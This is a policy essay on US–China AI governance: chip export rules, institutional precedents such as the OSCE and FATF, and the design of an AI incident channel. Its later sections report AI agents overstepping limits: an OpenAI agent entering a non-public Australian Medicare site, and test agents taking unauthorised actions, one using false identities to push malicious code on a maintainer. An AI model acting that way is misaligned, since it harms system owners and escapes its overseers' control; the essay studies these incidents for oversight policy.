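Bessent and He Lifeng run both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, so the two are linked in practice, whether or not anyone intended it. New American chip rules tested this link in November 2026. They require companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain US licences for the most advanced chips, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, citing Reuters, reported that overseas data centres serving Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licences. The US Commerce Department presented the rules as enforcement of existing controls.

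China's Commerce Ministry replied that the measures ran counter to understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Foreign Ministry made much the same complaint. Their complaint seems to concern the trade truce, particularly an unwritten part of it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals to the United States. Neither ministry appears to have accused the United States of breaking the September commitments on AI, which contain no promise about chips.

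Each side can claim that the other broke this bargain first. Bessent and other American officials had complained that Chinese shipments of rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller volumes than they expected. Without a text, nobody can say how many magnets China owed or whether closing a loophole in old chip controls counts as a new restriction. A similar quarrel began in May 2025, days after trade talks in Geneva, when the US Commerce Department warned that using AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei anywhere would violate American export controls. The department later softened the wording, but China still said the guidance seriously violated the Geneva consensus, as IstoÉ's *China diz que posição dos EUA sobre Huawei vai contra conversas* reported.

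The chip rules also show why it is risky to treat a government as one player. According to Global Times, the Commerce Department said it wrote them at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Bessent's department helped produce the rules days before he accompanied Trump to Shenzhen. Domestic events also gave the rules momentum. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that different American agencies had "different practices".

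The rules may change what an AI agreement is worth to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the rules work, China will be further behind, and Beijing could reasonably see a promise of mutual restraint as a promise to stay behind. Its officials would then find cheating more attractive. Washington might answer that a larger lead makes it safer for the United States to accept restraint, and both views could be right.

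So far China has kept the disputes separate. On 24 November, three days before the deadline, it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, who says Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further on chips. The suspension now expires with the rest of the trade truce, which includes tariff relief and China's pause on additional rare-earth controls. If the two governments let the truce lapse in January, Bessent and He would have to conduct the AI dialogue during a new trade war.

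## How regular meetings become institutions

Bessent and He would find it easier to keep the AI dialogue going through a trade war if someone ran it full time. As far as outsiders can tell, it consists so far of two senior officials, their trade negotiators and a date in November. Other political commitments began with little more, and a few grew into permanent organisations with staff and budgets without any legislature ratifying a founding treaty.

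The growth tends to follow a sequence:

1. The participants fix the date of their next meeting. Officials then have to prepare something to say, and people notice if the meeting doesn't happen.
2. Each government names a lead official, so the other side knows whom to call.
3. The lead officials set up working groups of specialists, who can meet more often and settle details that ministers have no time for.
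4. The members agree to report regularly on how they are carrying out the promise.
5. They pay for a secretariat, whose staff keep the records and prepare the next meeting even after an election has replaced the ministers.
6. They authorise someone to judge whether a member is keeping its word.

Governments give up a little more control at each stage, and many prefer to stop early. In *Organization without delegation* (2013), the political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal call the resulting bodies informal intergovernmental organisations. Their member states meet regularly and share an explicit purpose but have not written it into a treaty. These organisations have a clear membership but no independent secretariat, headquarters or permanent staff. The G20 is an example.

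Vabulas and Snidal argue that informal bodies offer speed, secrecy and freedom to change course, much the same attractions Lipson saw in informal agreements. A formal organisation suits governments better when they need neutral information, want to hold one another to a commitment or face years of routine work. Vabulas and Snidal later compiled a dataset of about 260 informal bodies, so a body without staff isn't necessarily unfinished. An informal body would suit the exchange of urgent warnings between Washington and Beijing, which would benefit from speed and secrecy, but limits on training runs would need the neutral information and routine work that a formal organisation handles better.

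### From the Helsinki Final Act to the OSCE

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. Moscow wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, while Western governments wanted promises on human rights, family reunions and working conditions for journalists. The signatories set up no organisation, but they agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how each had carried out the Act. They also promised to publish the Act at home, and Soviet newspapers printed it.

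The date of the Belgrade meeting gave people outside the governments a deadline. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to collect evidence of Soviet violations. A month later, the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, which gave Western delegates another case to raise there.

After five months in Belgrade, the delegates could agree on little except to meet again in Madrid in 1980. The Madrid meeting opened while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, broke off for eight months in 1982 after Poland's government imposed martial law, and ended only in September 1983. It led to several specialised meetings, including the one in Stockholm that produced the first military inspections of the Helsinki process. At the next main meeting, which ended in Vienna in January 1989, the participants agreed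 to answer one another's questions about human rights cases and to meet about them on request.

The conference got a secretariat in November 1990, 15 years after the original promise. In the Charter of Paris, leaders agreed that their foreign ministers would meet at least once a year. They also set up a small secretariat in Prague, a conflict prevention centre in Vienna and an elections office in Warsaw, and decided how to share the costs. The end of the Cold War had given them common aims and new work, such as observing elections and calming disputes over minorities. In December 1994 they renamed the conference the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and stated that the new name did not change its legal status. The OSCE now has 57 participating states and still has no founding treaty.

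OSCE members have limited power to investigate one another. Under a procedure agreed in Moscow in 1991, a state with the support of nine others can have experts examine another state's human rights record without its consent. In March 2022, 45 states used the procedure over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the experts reported serious violations of the laws of war.

The OSCE needs every member's agreement for nearly all its decisions, which has limited what it can do. Russia ended the organisation's monitoring mission in Ukraine in 2022 by refusing to renew it, and the members failed to agree on a full annual budget in any year from 2022 to 2025. Because the OSCE has no founding treaty, its staff depend on each country's own law for their immunities. A 2007 draft convention that would have fixed this has not taken effect, partly because Russia wanted a founding charter as well.

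Like the Final Act, the US–China texts of September 2026 set a date for a follow-up meeting. But the delegates in Belgrade had to discuss what their governments had done since 1975, whereas the AI Dialogue's only stated purpose is to exchange views. The two governments could bring it much closer to the Helsinki model by adding one sentence that asks each side to report at every meeting what it has done to set up the incident channel.

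### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) went further than the OSCE in judging its members, and did so much faster. G7 leaders created it in Paris in July 1989 to fight drug-money laundering. It began with 16 members and in April 1990 published 40 recommendations on matters such as identifying bank customers and reporting suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, and the FATF has no founding treaty. Its secretariat is housed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

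The FATF's members started by assessing themselves, and within about two years they were also evaluating one another. In a modern evaluation, a team of finance, legal and police experts from other members studies a country's laws and then visits for about two weeks. The team rates the country on each of the 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of whether its system works in practice. All the members discuss the draft before the FATF publishes it. The country can dispute its ratings, but it can't veto the report.

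The FATF also put pressure on countries by listing them publicly. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, most of them small offshore financial centres. Russia, which was also on the list, passed a money-laundering law in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. Today the FATF keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

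Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank that handles payments from a listed country faces more checks and legal risk, so it may charge more or refuse the business. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The size of the effect is uncertain because countries often have other economic troubles when they are listed, but a reduction is plausible.

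Listing works less well against the most powerful members, and it is better at getting countries to pass laws than at getting them to use those laws effectively. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but the FATF has never listed the country. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had adequate laws and rules, but far fewer were using them effectively.

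The Treasury leads the American delegation to the FATF, and China has been a member since 2007, so both governments have experience of peer evaluation. The FATF's penalty would be harder to copy, because banks can cut off a country only when the whole world wants access to dollars. The closest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips, but the United States already restricts China's access for other reasons, so threatening to restrict it over a broken AI promise would have less effect.

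### A body that stayed informal

The seven governments that created the FATF had set up the Missile Technology Control Regime two years earlier, and it still fits Vabulas and Snidal's definition closely. Its members, now 35, follow common guidelines on exporting missile technology, which are strictest for systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They hold an annual plenary under a rotating chair, and the French foreign ministry handles the correspondence. The regime has no secretariat, no peer evaluation and no penalty for a member that ignores the guidelines.

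The regime could stay small because each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. The members mainly need to exchange intelligence and tell one another which exports they have refused. National law can also supply penalties the regime lacks. Since 1990, for example, American law has required sanctions on foreign companies involved in certain missile sales.

The regime's consensus rule has restricted its membership and slowed changes to its guidelines. China promised the United States in the early 1990s that it would observe the guidelines, then applied to join in 2004, but the members have never admitted it. The United States wanted looser rules for large drones but could not persuade every member to agree, so in 2020 it announced that it would interpret the existing rules more loosely on its own. In an AI arrangement without staff or reviewers, each government could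 likewise end up deciding for itself which models or incidents the promise covers.

### Summits, scientists and testing institutes

Each AI summit since Bletchley Park has led to another, which is the first step in the sequence, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. But the series has no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses its own theme. Britain chose "safety", France "action" and India "impact". A government that makes a promise at one summit may therefore not be asked about it at the next. Participants in the Helsinki meetings, which were duller and more hostile, kept returning to the same text.

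The *International AI Safety Report* may be the summits' most durable product. Governments at Bletchley commissioned this review of the scientific evidence, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute supports about 100 contributing experts, and about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate members of its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team deliberately makes no policy recommendations, and no one in the process assesses whether governments have kept their promises. China took part in both editions, but the United States declined to endorse the second, which makes it harder to present the report as an account of the risks that Washington and Beijing share.

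Government testing institutes formed a second lasting group. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same members and the UK as coordinator. The UK had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

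The renaming probably helped to keep the Trump administration in the network. It narrowed the network's public purpose from safety to measurement, which is a real drawback, but technical staff can still run joint tests. China's absence is a larger problem. Chinese researchers have formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it does not belong to the network, so the network's working groups give American and Chinese specialists no regular place to meet.

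### The United Nations and China's new organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority, although it has two American members, the same number as China.

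The panel's main job is to write and present a yearly summary of the evidence to the Global Dialogue, without recommending particular policies. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. It has a schedule, staff support from the UN Secretariat and expert reports, but it has no commitments to review for compliance. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these UN efforts cannot produce binding law and that nobody is discussing a UN treaty on AI.

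China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records another eight signatories at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. By November there were 38. The first 37, listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, include neither India nor any G7 member. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, also relays a Chinese estimate that these countries hold nearly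 half the world's population, though about 40 per cent seems closer.

WAICO is the clearest case of great powers turning talk about AI into a treaty. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, as *Beijing Daily* reported, less than four months after the signing. China was the first country to ratify, and its foreign ministry said work to get the organisation running would continue, according to the business news site Yicai. Russia followed without a parliamentary vote. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government resolution accepting the agreement, the broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November.

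It is less certain that the agreement has entered into force, which requires three ratifications. Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants, reported that the agreement took effect on 26 November but did not name a third country that had ratified it. Russia's resolution also took effect that day, so the site may have confused the two events.

Helsinki and the FATF started with promises and added staff later, while WAICO's founders did the reverse. As Magliveras explains, the agreement provides for a Secretariat and a Council of all the members that meets annually. Members will pay contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and the organisation can earn revenue from its projects. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

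The Council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so if all 38 signatories ratified, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those could pass a decision. If only three had ratified, two of them could meet and decide without the third. Magliveras regards this as a serious risk while the organisation is new, because a couple of governments could run a supposedly global body.

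WAICO's secretariat will have little to check. Its members agree to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train officials, coordinate rules and technical standards, and collaborate on open-source software. They do not agree to limit their own models or open them to inspection, and the agreement covers only civilian AI. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day adopt binding rules, but the functions he describes mostly involve cooperation and aid. China and Russia have ratified or accepted an AI treaty, but it contains less about dangerous systems than the unratified texts of September 2026.

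### The US–China AI Dialogue

The bilateral talks have none of WAICO's formal structure, but unusually powerful officials lead them. Mint describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. He and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the New York talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). AI was one item at the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. According to Global Times, China's Commerce Ministry said afterwards that it would use the same mechanism to stay in touch about follow-up work.

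The arrangement has clear advantages. The trade negotiators already know one another, have staff and meet often, so they could start preparing the November round without waiting months for a new office. Bessent and He can also take a problem straight to their presidents.

But trade officials are not an obvious choice to decide when an AI model has become dangerous. Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing models before release. In a commentary for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Discussing either subject would require engineers and people from the testing institutes, but neither government has announced a working group that includes them.

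The governments have moved further on trade. The Board of Trade is the best current comparison because the same governments set it up in the same year.

| | US–China AI Dialogue | Board of Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents' agreement | September 2026 | May 2026 |
| First meeting | 20 September, in New York, during trade talks | 13 November, by video |
| Task | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To work on mutual tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods |
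| Working groups | None announced | Agriculture, which met in Beijing on 23–24 November |
| Next session | Reportedly 27 November, with no public account of it by early December | No date announced for the agriculture group |

The Board of Trade's lead over the AI Dialogue is smaller than it may appear from the table. The Board took about six months to hold its first meeting, and only a little over two months have passed since the presidents announced the AI Dialogue. The agriculture group's first session was also modest. According to *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, an account of the Chinese statement in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, officials discussed market access and farm regulations and agreed to keep talking through the group. They announced no specific deals.

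Still, the Board has a task with countable results, and it has already passed part of it to specialists. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results could build trust. An AI working group could start with something similarly narrow, such as a form for reporting incidents, without waiting for the two sides to agree on superintelligence.

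Even the channel's status now seems less certain than in September, when both governments said they had agreed to establish it. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported in November that Bessent hoped to build it with China, and The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism. These are journalists' words, and Bessent himself still spoke of the channel as agreed. But it has probably not opened, since an official would likely have said so.

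The dialogue also depends heavily on two men. Bessent will leave office by January 2029, and He Lifeng, who is 71, may retire after the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027. The AI Dialogue has barely begun to build what Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls "institutional capacity". Sun told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they create enough of it that presidents no longer have to step into every dispute.

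Regular meetings alone would not be enough to create a lasting institution. From 2009 to 2016 the United States and China held an annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue, co-led by the US treasury secretary and attended by officials from many agencies on both sides. It was far more developed than today's AI talks. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced it with four new dialogues, and the economic one met only once, that July, without producing a joint statement. Even after eight years of meetings, neither government had a reason to fear the consequences of stopping.

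### Two countries or all of them

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models, so an agreement between their governments could cover much of the danger. Two governments can also exchange details of an accident that neither would describe in front of 190 others. Each has only one other party to satisfy, which matters when the technology changes in months. A small body also seems to be the only kind that Trump, who is hostile to "globalist" rules, is willing to join.

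The usual case for universal membership is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how governments manage it. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of WAICO, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same Shanghai conference, Xi called for a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country, according to The Daily Jagran. China gains influence from this position, because it would have many more friends in a universal body than in one limited to the main AI powers, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

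A limit on training that covered only American and Chinese territory would also have a practical weakness, because companies can train models wherever they can find chips and electricity. The American chip rules of November 2026 extend to Southeast Asia and Brazil for that reason. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which the rules cover and whose help Washington would need, have all signed the WAICO agreement, joining an AI organisation that includes China but not the United States.

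How many countries need to take part depends on the commitment. Two governments can run an incident channel by themselves, and waiting for universal agreement would only delay it. A limit on training would eventually need to include every country with large data centres. The FATF's history suggests that a small group can write rules that many other countries later adopt. Sixteen members wrote its standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to them, mostly through regional bodies.

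The FATF also shows why outsiders might object. None of its own members appeared on its June 2000 list, and the small states that did had no part in writing the rules. Washington and Beijing could reduce such objections by letting other governments comment on a draft before expecting anyone to follow it. The UN's Global Dialogue would be a reasonable place to do this, if the United States agreed to use it.

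Additional members can help the main rivals too. At Madrid in the early 1980s, neutral and non-aligned countries such as Austria, Finland, Switzerland and Yugoslavia wrote the compromise drafts that became the basis of the final text. American and Soviet diplomats could accept wording from Austria or Finland that they would have rejected from each other. Bessent and He have no third party to draft compromises for them.

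## How an incident channel would work

The most specific job Bessent and He have left is to write rules for the incident channel that their presidents agreed to create in September. The equipment could be as simple as a secure mail system and a telephone at each end. Most of the difficulty is in what each side must do before it sends a warning and after it receives one.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers. The table shows what would have to happen for Beijing to get a useful warning, and how much of that the two governments had announced by early December 2026.

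| Step | In the port example | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices that its agent has left the test | Nothing |
| Domestic report | The company tells a US agency | Nothing |
| Threshold | Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to tell China | The channel is for "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", which neither government has defined |
| Message | A US official warns Beijing | An agreement to establish the channel, with no opening date |
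| Acknowledgement | A Chinese official confirms that the warning has arrived | Nothing |
| Technical follow-up | Engineers stop the agent and check the port's systems | Nothing |
| Review | Both governments later examine what went wrong | Nothing specific, though the AI Dialogue could do it |

The American proposal was slightly more precise before the September summit than after it. *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Bessent had described a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the warnings might cover a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or an autonomous system whose actions the other side could mistake for an attack. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence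 dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House left these details out of its fact sheet.

The November talks produced no public decision on the channel's threshold, its staff or any duty to respond. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an "action plan" for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could include the channel's rules, but neither government has said it will.

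### Making companies report

A government can only warn others about incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. They could agree on a threshold for telling each other only after those systems were in place. Several jurisdictions already have such reporting rules, but their triggers and deadlines differ widely.

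| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline after the company learns of it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The code allows 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
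| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same events as in California, after amendments | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
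| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Network incidents above a set grade, such as a leak of data on more than a million people or losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police and the sector's own regulator |

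The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. It also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of the incident's end. The EU has separate reporting rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, but has postponed most of the duties for those systems until December 2027.

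The channel would begin with American companies reporting incidents to the federal government, but federal rules on this are voluntary. Companies have to report to California and, from January, to New York. California may pass a report on to the federal government but doesn't have to. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published recommended practices for "control incidents" on 16 October. They define these as significant actions that a highly capable agent takes without instruction and that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight. The port example fits this definition well, but a company that didn't report such an incident would not break the guidance.

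China's deadlines are far shorter, but its rules tell network operators how to handle incidents on their own systems. They don't clearly require a Chinese AI company to report that its agent has broken into someone else's network abroad, which is the event Washington would most want to hear about. Beijing does seem to be moving in this direction. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group.

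Elmgren and Koh disagree with Triolo about the order of work. They accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think waiting for it to mature would take too long. They are probably right that negotiators should start now, because agreeing on forms and contacts will take months. But the channel will carry very little information until companies have to report incidents.

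### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows where delays in reporting can arise. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and reported no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the intrusion in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

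OpenAI therefore took between 44 and 74 days to notice what its agent had done, depending on when in August it found out. The Australian government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. Even at the low end, detection took more than half the total time, and no diplomatic arrangement could have shortened it, because OpenAI had nothing to report until it noticed.

A reporting law could have shortened the later delay. New York's law allows 72 hours from discovery, so a regulator would have had the report by some date between 4 August and 3 September, depending on when in August OpenAI discovered the incident. California's 15 days would have moved that range to between 16 August and 15 September. If OpenAI found out at the very end of August, it told Australia sooner than California's deadline would have required. The incident also probably did not meet California's definition, since nobody died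 or was injured. The EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but OpenAI would have sent that report to the European Commission, which would have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

A channel between the United States and Australia could have saved time only if Washington knew before Canberra did, and no public evidence suggests it did. The two countries are close allies whose intelligence agencies share information constantly. They had plenty of ways to talk about the Medicare portal, but as far as outsiders can tell, neither knew there was anything to discuss.

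An incident channel might have helped if Australian officials had noticed a strange visitor in June and asked Washington whether it belonged to an American company. OpenAI could then have searched its logs weeks earlier. Letting the victim ask first seems at least as important between the United States and China, since a country under apparent attack will often be the first to know that something is wrong. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, and a government that receives a question should have to ask its domestic companies and reply by a set time.

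### Which incidents to report

The published proposals differ on whether the Medicare intrusion would trigger the channel. Triolo expects the likely trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would include the Medicare intrusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents with grave physical or economic consequences, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The Medicare intrusion, which involved looking around a statistics website, would fall well short of that.

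Elmgren and Koh also set a high threshold. For them, an incident is a single event in which an AI system fails, does something unexpected, or falls into the hands of hackers or other misusers, and the danger to people or property is so great that the authorities must react quickly and on a large scale. A model whose performance gradually worsens would therefore not count. Nor would a clear attack by one state on the other, which they would leave to other channels. Excluding attacks makes sense in principle but could be hard to apply in the first hours, when both governments may be unsure whether the event is an attack.

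Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, whatever its cause. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue think leaders could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

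No single threshold for urgent calls can suit both a statistics website and a nuclear command network. A low threshold would also produce a great many calls. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some of the companies' safeguards switched off. According to Eurasia Review, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

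These incidents are worth knowing about, but they don't each justify an urgent call to a Chinese vice premier. The governments could keep urgent calls for events that threaten serious harm or could be mistaken for an attack, and periodically exchange a list of lesser cases and near misses. Eurasia Review's article suggests that each entry describe the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how its operators contained it and the effects. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges for another reason, to keep the people at each end in practice.

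### Sending a message and getting an answer

Before 1963, an urgent message between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) retells the Soviet ambassador's memory of handing telegrams to a messenger and praying that he would not stop to chat with a girl. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a hotline that used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages gave translators time to work and made it harder for a leader to mishear or blurt something out. Operators sent test messages every hour to catch faults quickly.

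On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the planes were going only to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly need to explain an alarming event that the other side can already see.

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, but these lines have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls also went unanswered in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In February 2023, after the US air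 force shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for the call.

None of this is due to technical failure. Beijing sometimes refuses to answer to show displeasure, and Chinese officials may also be unwilling to pick up the phone before the leadership has settled on a position. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, while Beijing has rarely used its crisis lines in actual crises. But Ruhl mentions reports that the defence link carried American reassurances in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack. However, that link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so it would be useless if an AI agent were loose in a port.

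Negotiators could reduce the problem by separating the acknowledgement from the reply. Confirming that a message has arrived commits a government to nothing, so the rules could require a duty officer to do it within, say, 15 minutes, without seeking permission. The substantive answer could follow once ministers had met. Each government would need an officer on duty around the clock, because 2 p.m. in Washington in December is 3 a.m. in Beijing.

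The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the best model for such a desk. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in September 1987 and opened them the following April, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Staff on duty around the clock exchange notices in standard formats about missile launches, inspections and other treaty matters. The centers exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. Most were routine, which is a large part of their value, because regular messages showed the staff that the link worked and what a normal message looked like.

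In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the same centres for warnings about cyber incidents. In October 2016 Obama's officials reportedly used them to send Moscow a message objecting to its interference in the American election, and received a noncommittal reply. The centres delivered the message promptly, but neither government had promised to do more than receive such messages.

Elmgren and Koh would copy the American centre's structure. An AI centre could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models with the leading American developers. On the Chinese side, they suggest pairing the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian agencies because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. But the most dangerous incident might begin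 inside the armed forces, and a civilian office would learn of it late or never, so each centre would need at least one military officer on its staff.

Bessent's Treasury and He's trade officials conduct the present AI Dialogue, but neither has the engineers or overnight staff to run an incident channel. Triolo expects the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI institutes or new regulatory bodies.

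A duty to respond to messages is unlikely soon. Elmgren and Koh recommend a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats it as a confidence-building measure, in which governments exchange information to prevent misjudgement, without enforcement or verification. Yet people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted to discuss what happens when a government fails to report. A duty to acknowledge every message and answer questions within a day would be a sensible middle position, since each side would have to reply promptly but could decide what it can reveal.

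### Reviewing incidents afterwards

Hotlines don't correct the behaviour that causes incidents. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two navies' leaders signed in Moscow in May 1972, set rules such as keeping clear of ships in formation and not aiming guns or missiles at the other side in mock attacks. It also required the parties to meet within a year to review how the rules were working, and the reviews became annual.

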